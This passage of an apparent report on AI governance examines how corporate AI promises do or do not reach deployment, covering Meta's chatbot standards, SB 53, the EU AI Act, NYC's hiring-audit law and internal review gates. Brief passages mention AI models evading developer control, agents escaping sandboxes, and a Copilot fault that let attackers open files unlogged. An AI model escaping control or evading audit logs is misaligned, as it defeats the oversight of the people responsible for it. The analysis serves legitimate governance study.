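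At Google, DeepMind wanted the stricter rule and the parent company weakened it. Most research on subsidiaries assumes the reverse, that a distant unit is tempted to weaken the stricter rule headquarters wants. DeepMind staff who trusted Google and identified with it would have been less likely to object.

### Meta's two sets of rules

At Meta, an internal document stood between the promise and the launch. In August 2025 Reuters reported on the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages and set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual". It also allowed them to make false statements about real people, so long as they added that the statements were untrue.

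Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the document. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibit content that sexualises children. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but declined to provide the revised text. Two weeks later the company said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

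Suppose a contractor has to judge a chatbot's flirtatious reply to a 14-year-old. The contractor finds a matching example marked acceptable in the standards and approves the reply. On the ladder described earlier, this person knows the rule, follows the procedure and perhaps even believes in it. An auditor who checked the work against the standards would record full compliance, but a parent who had read Meta's public policy would rightly say that the company had broken its word.

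Meta had two conflicting policies, so daily work could follow one exactly and still violate the other. The usual account of decoupling, in which daily work drifts away from formal policy, fits this case poorly. The error arose when somebody turned a general prohibition into worked examples. Companies can't avoid that step, because a contractor can't tell from "do not sexualise children" how to handle a borderline compliment. Writing the examples was a kind of translation, like the changes that the French and Dutch managers made to their company's reporting system, except that it happened at the centre and several departments approved it.

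The passages may have been mistakes, as Meta said. A 200-page document contains many examples, and the standards included a caution that they did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. Each department may have read for its own kind of risk and assumed that another had considered children. But spotting these passages did not take an expert, and Meta corrected them only after a journalist found them. The standards record only what Meta permitted, so the reports don't show how often its chatbots spoke to children in this way.

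Wang and colleagues scored companies from public documents, so they could not have considered this rulebook when they gave Meta the point for protecting children.

### Who could have said no?

| | GPT-4 in Bing in India | DeepMind's technology in Google Cloud | Meta's chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Microsoft and OpenAI together | Google, first to DeepMind's leaders and later to the public | Meta, to the public |
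| Who could launch | Microsoft's Bing team | Google Cloud | Meta's product teams |
| Who could stop it | The safety board on paper, Microsoft's executives in practice | Google's executives | Meta's executives and the departments that approved the standards |
| Who knew | The safety board and at least one OpenAI director, both late | DeepMind's staff, partly from press reports | Staff and contractors, but not parents |

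The same remedy would not have worked in all three cases. The reviewers of the Indian test apparently never had the chance to object, because the procedure relied on the launching team to notify them. A technical lock that kept Bing from serving an unapproved model to anyone outside the company would have forced the team to seek approval. At Google, such a lock would have changed nothing in 2026, because the executives who could have refused the Pentagon had already rewritten the rule that a reviewer would apply. Meta's reviewers approved the standards, so a compulsory review would have let the same answers through.

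Better information would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. OpenAI's directors could have questioned Microsoft about India if they had known in time. Parents could have kept their children away from Meta's chatbots, or complained, if the company had published its examples along with its principles. DeepMind's employees already knew enough by May 2024 to write to their leaders, and two years later they were still asking to take part in Google's deployment reviews.

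## Does legal enforcement carry commitments down to deployment?

Companies can weaken their promises about AI almost whenever they like, as Google did when it removed its pledge on weapons. The law can limit that freedom in three ways. A regulator can act against a company whose public safety claim turns out to be false. A legislature can require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A legislature can also put duties directly on the hospital, employer or other organisation that uses a system, whatever the developer has promised.

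| Route | Example | Whom it binds | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | The US Federal Trade Commission Act | Whoever makes the claim | Misleading consumers about something that matters to them |
| Disclosure law | California's SB 53 | The developer of a very large model | Failing to publish a safety framework, or to follow it |
| Deployer law | The EU AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 | The organisation that uses the system | Failing to perform a listed duty, such as human oversight or a bias audit |

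Courts have barely applied most of this law to AI. Much of the news about it covers investigations and complaints, which establish far less than a finding does.

### When a safety claim is false

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a false safety claim without a law about AI, because its founding act already bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Brinsa (2026) explains the two tests in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*. A company deceives consumers if it says or leaves out something important in a way likely to mislead a reasonable person. It treats them unfairly if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires the FTC to prove that anyone meant to mislead.

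Deception law creates more risk for companies that make precise promises, because those are easier to prove false, although they are also the promises the public can use. An investigator can check a claim that an AI agent runs in an isolated environment by finding out whether the agent got out, while a principle like "AI systems should be understandable" is hard to prove false.

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With those files, the FTC's lawyers could compare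 what a company told customers with what its engineers knew at the time, which outside scorers have never been able to do.

On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk for investors, so this statement is weak evidence that any model will change.

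All of this is still at the investigation stage, and a subpoena doesn't mean that the FTC thinks a company broke the law. The agency can also order companies to provide information so that it can study an industry without pursuing a specific enforcement action, as Lennett (2025) notes in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. In September 2025, a month after Meta's internal chatbot standards became public, it used such orders to make seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that a group of US states began a separate investigation of OpenAI in 2026 over possible harm to users.

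Deception law could reach a subsidiary indirectly. Suppose the Canadian software group in the invented case had written on its website that a nurse reads every message its program marks as not urgent. Once the Warsaw office made the nurse's review a recommendation rather than a condition, that statement would have been false for Poland, even if everyone in Canada believed it. The FTC would have little reason to act for Polish patients, but under a similar rule the group couldn't defend itself by saying headquarters didn't know. Such a rule would give headquarters a reason to find out what its subsidiaries have agreed to.

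The group could correct the falsehood by making the hospitals provide the nurse or by deleting the sentence. Deleting it is much cheaper, and a regulator with only a deception case may have to accept the deletion.

### California's rule for the largest developers

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026 and makes commitments harder to delete. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

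The developer decides most of what its framework contains, but it must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, pre-release review, and internal arrangements for making sure staff carry out the framework. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Outsiders can then tell whether the developer broke a commitment or revised it, without having to find old versions.

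SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who repeated a subsidiary's false report might therefore have a defence, although relying on the report without ever checking it might not be reasonable.

California's law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, towards the $500 million threshold. A rich parent therefore can't stay under that threshold by putting its model into a small company with no sales. But the main duties fall on the company that trained the model, so a foreign sales subsidiary that configures the model for customers needs no framework of its own. The law leaves the developer to decide whether its own framework includes rules for that subsidiary.

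The risks that count are also extreme. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
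- by evading the control of its developer or user

The program in Warsaw could delay treatment for hundreds of patients over a year without meeting this definition.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty under the framework rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, that is at most 0.2% of the group's annual revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 relies on policies and reports and does not make developers liable for downstream harm. A customer injured by a badly configured system would have to rely on another law.

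### The complaint about OpenAI's risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit and self-described AI industry watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 more than once. In February 2026 it objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that it thought the company's Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said Midas had misread it. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

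In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as Microsoft's. OpenAI designated this one as its framework under SB 53. It describes three tiers of risk for each of three categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. Its approach to a fourth category, harmful manipulation, is still "exploratory".

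In its next complaint, in September, Midas alleged that OpenAI had launched a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself, then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them in any category (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published tests under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. But Midas says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

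OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

The new framework leaves OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it also says that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the framework, there should be a public summary. If it didn't, it would need to explain how it followed the framework. Its best answer may be that the tests in its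 existing reports cover the same dangers under another name. The complaint about manipulation looks weaker, because manipulation is not on California's list of catastrophic risks.

A missing tier could be more than a clerical error, since OpenAI has tied different safeguards to different tiers. But this is an allegation by Midas, not a finding by the Attorney General or a court. Even a finding against OpenAI would concern what the company assessed and published before a central release, not how any customer or subsidiary had used the model.

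The two disputes also illustrate how making a promise binding can make it more cautious. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that will have to obey its own rules has good reason to have lawyers draft them cautiously. OpenAI describes the new framework as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the older one may go beyond them. SB 53 may therefore no longer compel OpenAI to follow the more ambitious document, though the ban on misleading statements could still cover what the company says about it. There is no evidence in the record that OpenAI separated the documents for this reason. The European Union also wanted a public summary of its safety practices, and writing one text for both regulators would be an ordinary way to save work.

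### Duties for whoever uses the system

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to regulate the use of AI as well as its development. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Both have duties if the system is "high-risk", a class that includes many systems for hiring, education, credit and emergency healthcare.

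The provider has to manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or basic rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

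If the hypothetical urgency program is high-risk, the Canadian group would be the provider and the Polish hospitals the deployers. The Warsaw subsidiary would probably be an importer, which must check that the provider has done its assessment and supplied the documentation. But under the Act, an importer becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

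Raising the urgency score might well qualify if Canada had assessed the program only at its old setting. Warsaw would then take on the provider's duties, including a new assessment, because of a change that nobody in Canada had to approve. If Canada had assessed a range of settings that included the new one, the change would be routine. A careful provider would therefore write down in advance which settings a subsidiary may alter, and by how much.

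The hospitals' duty of oversight would also apply regardless of what the sales contract said about nurses. But the duty wouldn't require a nurse to read every message within an hour. A hospital might meet the letter of the law with a trained nurse who was too rushed to catch mistakes, which would be another case of means–ends decoupling.

These duties have not started. The dates, which the EU has changed once already, now fall in stages:

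- Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain uses outright, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. The bans cover deployers as well as providers.
- Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
- The duties for most high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that May to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

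Nobody can yet measure whether the high-risk rules change what a hospital or a subsidiary does. One early effect is on who is responsible for compliance. OpenAI's new framework assigns its European duties to OpenAI Ireland Limited and its California duties to a different company in the group, according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions. A regulator in Brussels therefore has a named subsidiary to pursue. But being named in the framework is not enough to let the Irish company delay a model that executives in San Francisco want to release.

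### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. These duties fall on the employer even if another company built the tool. An employer that breaks the law can owe $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and penalties can accumulate daily.

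*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested the law by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The count can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law, because an employer has to post one only if it uses a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person. One employer may post nothing because it uses no such tool. Another may use one but decide, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters still make the choice. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds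 no audit can't tell whether the employer had to post one.

The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 audits would mean that 45% had complied with the posting rule if the law covered 40 employers, but only 6% if it covered 300. Only the employers know whether they were covered, and each initially decides that for itself.

The audits that employers did post may also make these tools look fairer than they typically are. An audit reports an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 27% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong motive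 to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, since publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fine.

A regulator with the right to ask questions could resolve much of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, though they were assessing the department's work, not deciding cases against employers. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two. The auditors also placed test calls to the city's information line about tools covered by the law, and three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

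A complaint system suits this law badly because applicants who get a rejection email usually can't tell whether software or a recruiter turned them down, so they don't know they have anything to complain about. Neither study measured whether employers changed their tools or hiring, which is the effect the law was meant to have.

### Inspectors, threats and voluntary promises

Better evidence on enforcement comes from factories. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. The study compared their later compliance with that of other facilities to find out which of them did better.

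Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

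The results for threats and surveillance may differ because someone who promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. A manager who volunteers may already intend to improve, and regular inspection then keeps the work a priority. The study was observational, and regulators don't choose at random whom to inspect or threaten, so some differences between the facilities may have existed beforehand.

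The study is especially useful here because it measured facilities instead of whole companies. But the comparison with AI is limited, because inspectors can visit a factory and test its emissions, while hardly anyone inspects the offices that configure AI systems for customers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the latest large set of voluntary promises, will test how far this carries over. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and the FTC confirmed its investigation the next day, as Brinsa notes. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls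 are due by 31 January 2027.

Under this schedule, the auditors may start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. A safety team at headquarters would also meet the December deadline even if it had no say over a foreign sales office. Microsoft is not among the six.

The companies made these promises voluntarily, but a false claim to have kept them could still be deceptive. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls but had shown the auditor almost nothing, the FTC could apply the same test it uses for any other claim. The promises are at least easy to check because they come with dates, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that someone should check them.

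### A judgment that changes the product

The strongest recent order against a technology company concerns social media, not AI safety, but it came from a lawsuit that was partly about deception. American states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data from children under 13. The parties settled a week after the trial began in August 2026.

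The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the deal on 26 August for a coalition of 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved it the same day and that the deal before her included 29 states. Other states will receive their money once their own judgments are in place. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability, so the states obtained a binding order without a court finding that Meta had deceived anyone.

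PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that went through the exhibits, calculates that the payments could reach about $17.2 billion over ten years. About $12.2 billion of that is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube become subject to similar limits and, in some cases, have to make similar payments.

Meta must also limit teenagers to two hours a day by default and block their use from midnight to six in the morning, and only a parent can loosen either restriction. It must hide like counts from them by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor with wide access will report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The settlement also forbids Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features, so the states could return to court over a claim that the FTC would otherwise have to investigate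 from the beginning.

To comply with the order, a product team has to build the two-hour limit, not just write a policy about teenagers' wellbeing, and anyone with a test account can check whether the limit works. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that legal risk persuaded product teams more than any other argument, and an order this specific leaves a team less to dispute.

Even so, Meta could meet parts of the settlement mainly by producing documents. It must interrupt teenagers with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and give the auditor data on how well the pauses work. According to PPC Land, Meta is presumed compliant on redesigning the pauses if it has documented an assessment, considered changes, and either made them or recorded why it didn't. Edelman described how courts came to accept an employer's own procedures as evidence of compliance. Under this clause, Meta's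 records might similarly be enough even if teenagers dismiss the pauses.

The rules on checking age are much harder to satisfy with paperwork. Meta must use methods that outside testers have measured, and within a year a commercially available method may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The states can ask for the error rate to check whether the product has changed.

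It is too early to judge the effect on teenagers, because the pauses are due in late December 2026 and most other product changes by late February 2027. The age checks apply to users in the states that settled, and the agreement creates no precedent abroad. Meta's managers in other countries can therefore leave their users' settings as they are, unless headquarters decides that running two versions of Instagram isn't worth the effort.

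## What makes a group rule change a local decision?

Court orders as specific as the one against Meta are rare, and that one applies in only one country. Without such an order, a corporate group mostly has to get its units to follow its rules itself, and it has five main ways to do so. It can block a launch until set conditions are met. It can fund its reviewers separately from the sales budget, or change what managers gain by launching. It can monitor its units through audits, logs and reports from staff. And it can employ people in the local office who know how to apply the rule to cases headquarters did not foresee.

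### What employees think works

For a 2022 study, Kelley asked people who work with AI what makes a company's principles take effect. She interviewed 49 employees of 24 financial organisations in 11 countries between December 2019 and July 2020. She began with seven components that earlier research had linked to effective codes of business conduct. Interviewees' answers to an open question added four more, which are the last four in the table.

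| Component | What the interviewees reported |
|---|---|
| Communication | About two thirds wanted the principles to reach everyone who works with AI, and the rest doubted the need |
| Management support | About 60% mentioned the importance of support from local managers |
| Training | Two thirds of the organisations had a programme |
| An ethics officer or committee | Three quarters had a group in charge of the principles, and a quarter had one person |
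| A way to report problems | Nearly everyone would use the whistleblower line for a deliberate breach, but they knew of no formal route for an accidental one |
| Enforcement | About a quarter of the organisations used audits |
| Measurement | Three people said their organisation measured whether staff followed the principles |
| Technical processes | Just over half had checklists or similar guidance, or were developing them |
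| Technical infrastructure | A quarter of the organisations seemed to have a complete list of their AI projects |
| Organisational structure | About half worked with a central AI team and thought it helped |
| An interdisciplinary approach | Almost 80% thought it important to involve outside experts |

These are the interviewees' opinions about what helps. Kelley called a component important if more than half of them discussed it, but she did not test whether organisations with more of the components made different decisions. She also approached AI ethics leaders first and asked them to suggest colleagues, so her sample probably favours people who took the principles seriously.

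Most of the organisations said they had trained their staff and put someone in charge, neither of which hinders a launch. Far fewer reported having audits, measurement or a list of their own projects, which they would need to catch a team that ignored the principles.

### A gate that can stop a launch

A release gate works by withholding something the team needs, such as access to the servers that customers use or a signature on the contract, until the reviewers approve the release.

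Microsoft's "Sensitive Uses" review is one of the better-documented gates. A team must report an AI system if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Specialists then set requirements for that system, which often go beyond the company's ordinary standard. Microsoft reports more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. In the year to June 2026, more than 30% of cases involved agents or other systems that act with some autonomy.

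Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also defines and periodically updates a category of "restricted" uses, according to what appears to be the company's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Under the new Deployer Chapter, a team cannot deploy another company's application for a restricted use.

The number of submissions doesn't show how many systems the reviewers refused, so individual cases are better evidence. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that it might mention findings the radiologist had never made. To meet their requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record without the radiologist's approval.

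That changes the product in a way a hospital can see. Whether it protects patients depends on how carefully radiologists read the drafts. By the end of the public preview, they were accepting half of the drafts unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the radiologists were too busy to check them carefully.

Microsoft's other examples are similar. When the company gave its Copilot assistant a voice, the team added a mechanism that blocks any output that differs too much from the voices on offer, so that Copilot can't imitate a real person. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, also went through the review. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it won't evaluate individual employees' performance. The link to the review is clearest for Smart Impression, because Microsoft explicitly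 attributes those changes to the reviewers' requirements, whereas the Cowork team might have added the approval step without a review.

Some companies have also turned customers away. In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had rejected a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of everyone they pulled over. Microsoft had concluded that the software, which was trained mostly on pictures of white men, would lead officers to hold too many innocent women and minorities for questioning. Claims Journal (2019) reported that Microsoft told the agency "this technology is not your answer".

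In a second example, from abroad, Smith said Microsoft had refused to install facial recognition across the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American non-profit, rated as not free. He said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Refused to Sell its Facial Recognition Tech to California Police*. A foreign sales office would normally be pleased to win such a contract.

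In September 2020, Google's cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend money to. After weeks of discussion, Google had decided that the system might perpetuate racial and gender biases. Insurance Journal's *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021) also reports that Google blocked new features for analysing emotions, and that IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. Panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions.

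All of these accounts come from the companies, which chose which refusals to discuss. Still, each rejected request meant that a customer did not get something it wanted to buy. It is harder to show that a written rule was responsible. A company president can refuse a sale without any policy, and if Google needed weeks to decide, its principles evidently weren't enough to settle the question.

A gate fails most simply when nobody submits the system for review. Microsoft relies on teams to report sensitive uses, and its joint safety board with OpenAI apparently relied on the Bing team in the same way before the test in India. A gate also misses anything that happens after launch, such as the hypothetical Warsaw office's change to its urgency score. Microsoft conducts almost fifty reviews of generative AI a week, and at that volume reviewers have to trust much of what the product teams tell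 them.

### Reviewers who don't depend on the sale

Reviewers may have the power to stop a launch but be afraid to use it. If the Warsaw office paid its reviewer from the sales budget, and the sales director wrote the reviewer's appraisal, blocking the hospital contract would take courage. The obvious remedy is to have someone outside the unit appoint, pay and dismiss the reviewer.

But independence can weaken reviewers' authority. The executives on Google's panels could turn a customer away because they were senior, but senior executives usually have to answer for revenue too. A separate ethics team has no sales target, but the ethics staff whom Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed often had to ask product teams to pay for the fixes they wanted. Kelley interviewed a manager in Singapore who worked in the largest of several data science teams spread across a bank. He said his team could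 write guidelines for the others, but "we can definitely not enforce and take responsibility for other teams". He thought this might be the bank's biggest ethics risk.

Reporting to headquarters doesn't protect a team either, because headquarters can cut it. In *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, Bove (March 2023) reported that technology companies were shrinking these teams while racing to release AI. An ethics team is easy to cut because it brings in no money and the harm it prevents doesn't appear in any accounts. The cuts show that such teams are vulnerable, but not whether companies released worse products as a result. Microsoft did continue its sensitive-use reviews.

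A group could make its reviewers more secure by fixing their budget for several years and requiring the board to approve any cut. It would also need to decide who hears appeals. An appeal would end the reviewer's independence if the Warsaw sales director could take a refusal to the head of the health division, whose bonus depends on the same contract.

### What the manager stands to gain

Product managers in earlier studies said their promotions depended on shipping products. None of Kelley's interviewees knew of any reward for following the AI principles. Several in Canada, Singapore and Europe thought a reward was unnecessary, because a company shouldn't have to pay people to behave properly. One executive in Singapore said employees who broke the bank's principles got negative "conduct points", which could reduce their bonus and chance of promotion.

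A simple model, with purely illustrative numbers, shows how such penalties are supposed to work. Suppose that a manager can gain €1 million by skipping a review and launching early. If headquarters finds out, the manager has to pay €10 million. A manager who cares only about money will comply when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from skipping the review.

With these numbers, the chance of detection has to exceed 1 million ÷ 10 million, or 10%. If it is 5%, the expected penalty is €500,000 and skipping the review pays. If it is 20%, the expected penalty is €2 million and the manager does better to comply. (If headquarters also takes back the €1 million, the threshold falls slightly, to one in eleven, or about 9%.)

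The chance of detection is usually lower than it looks, because several things have to go right. Suppose auditors examine 20% of launches and notice a skipped review in 40% of those. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, which is too low. Headquarters could respond in three ways:

- It could audit 30% of launches, which would raise the chance of detection to 12%.
- It could raise the penalty to €15 million, which would lower the threshold to about 6.7%.
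- It could speed up the review. If a shorter wait halved the gain from skipping it, the threshold would fall to 5%.

Faster reviews are probably the least appreciated of these, and the only one that product teams would welcome.

The model also depends on whether the penalty falls on the group or the manager. A regulator might fine the group €10 million while the manager loses only part of a bonus. If skipping the review earns the manager €50,000 and getting caught costs €40,000, the manager ends up €10,000 better off even if audits catch every skipped review. Similarly, about half of Kelley's interviewees expected an accidental breach of the AI principles to lead to an investigation but no direct penalty.

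That leniency may be sensible, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. A heavier penalty can make a breach harder to detect, so the two factors that multiply to give the expected penalty, its size and the chance of detection, are not independent.

The model leaves out belief, confusion and loyalty. A manager who believes that the review catches dangerous faults will ask for one even if nobody is checking. Short and Toffel's study is consistent with this, since factories that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do it if they had made the promise without an explicit threat. A confused manager, like the engineers in Warsaw, doesn't make the calculation.

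Managers' loyalties can affect whether they follow a group rule. A manager who trusts the parent company may follow the rule even against their own interest, while one who feels closer to a customer, or to a country at war, may break it despite a serious risk of dismissal. So the 10% is best understood as a warning that, if detection falls below it, the group is relying on its managers' goodwill, which it may not have earned.

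### What headquarters can find out

AstraZeneca, a drug company based in Britain with more than 76,000 employees, published principles for data and AI in November 2020. About a year later it hired an outside firm to audit how far its units had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit. They sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people.

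The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one full-time employee. The auditors looked at how the whole company governed AI, then examined selected projects in depth. They asked managers and developers open questions about how and why they had built each system, rather than use a checklist, which tends to turn an audit into box-ticking.

AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had trouble choosing projects and depended on the business to pick relevant ones. Microsoft's Deployer Chapter now requires teams to record each deployment in an internal registry, which would give an auditor a list to sample from if the teams fill it in.

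The auditors also ran no technical tests and did not examine code, data or model outputs. They read documents and talked to people. This surprised some of the staff, and one said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Such an audit could have shown whether the Warsaw office had a procedure for changing its settings, but not that the urgency score was too high for the hospitals' patients.

The rules were even harder to apply to systems from outside suppliers. AstraZeneca requires robust and inclusive training data, but neither the company nor its auditors could fully see what data its suppliers had used. One employee tried to get access to a partner's data and failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company's requirements are weaker for the systems it buys, managers may outsource the sensitive projects.

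Some of the audit's clearest effects came before it started. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because the audit was approaching, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. One interviewee worried that colleagues were paying too much attention to the audit itself and had to remind them that it was not the reason for the work. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether any AI system changed. AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, although some of the findings were probably unwelcome to the company.

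Between audits, headquarters can use logs, the records that software keeps of what people and programs do. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they can be incomplete. Microsoft describes a fault in Copilot that outside researchers discovered. An attacker could have used Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the audit log, the central record of what users and administrators do. A lack of suspicious entries in that log would therefore have been weak evidence that no one had exploited the fault. But Microsoft had also captured the activity in a second logging system. It searched more than 90 million records there, found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer, and fixed the fault.

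Logs also don't show what an event meant. A log in Warsaw could record exactly when an engineer raised the urgency score, but somebody in Canada would still have to know that the change mattered.

An employee who understands the change can explain it, if there is a safe way to do so. Kelley's interviewees would have used their whistleblower lines to report a colleague who deliberately broke the AI principles. For an honest mistake, such as a model that turned out to be unfair, they mostly suggested telling someone senior, though one pointed out that junior employees might not feel comfortable doing that. Yet honest mistakes are probably more common, and an engineer who has just noticed one may not think of it as misconduct.

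Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, and the reporting channel in its reforms after the Israel inquiry accepts anonymous reports. Anonymity protects employees less in a small subsidiary. If only three people in Warsaw know how the urgency score works and headquarters asks about it, the sales director can probably guess who reported it.

### People on the spot who can interpret the rule

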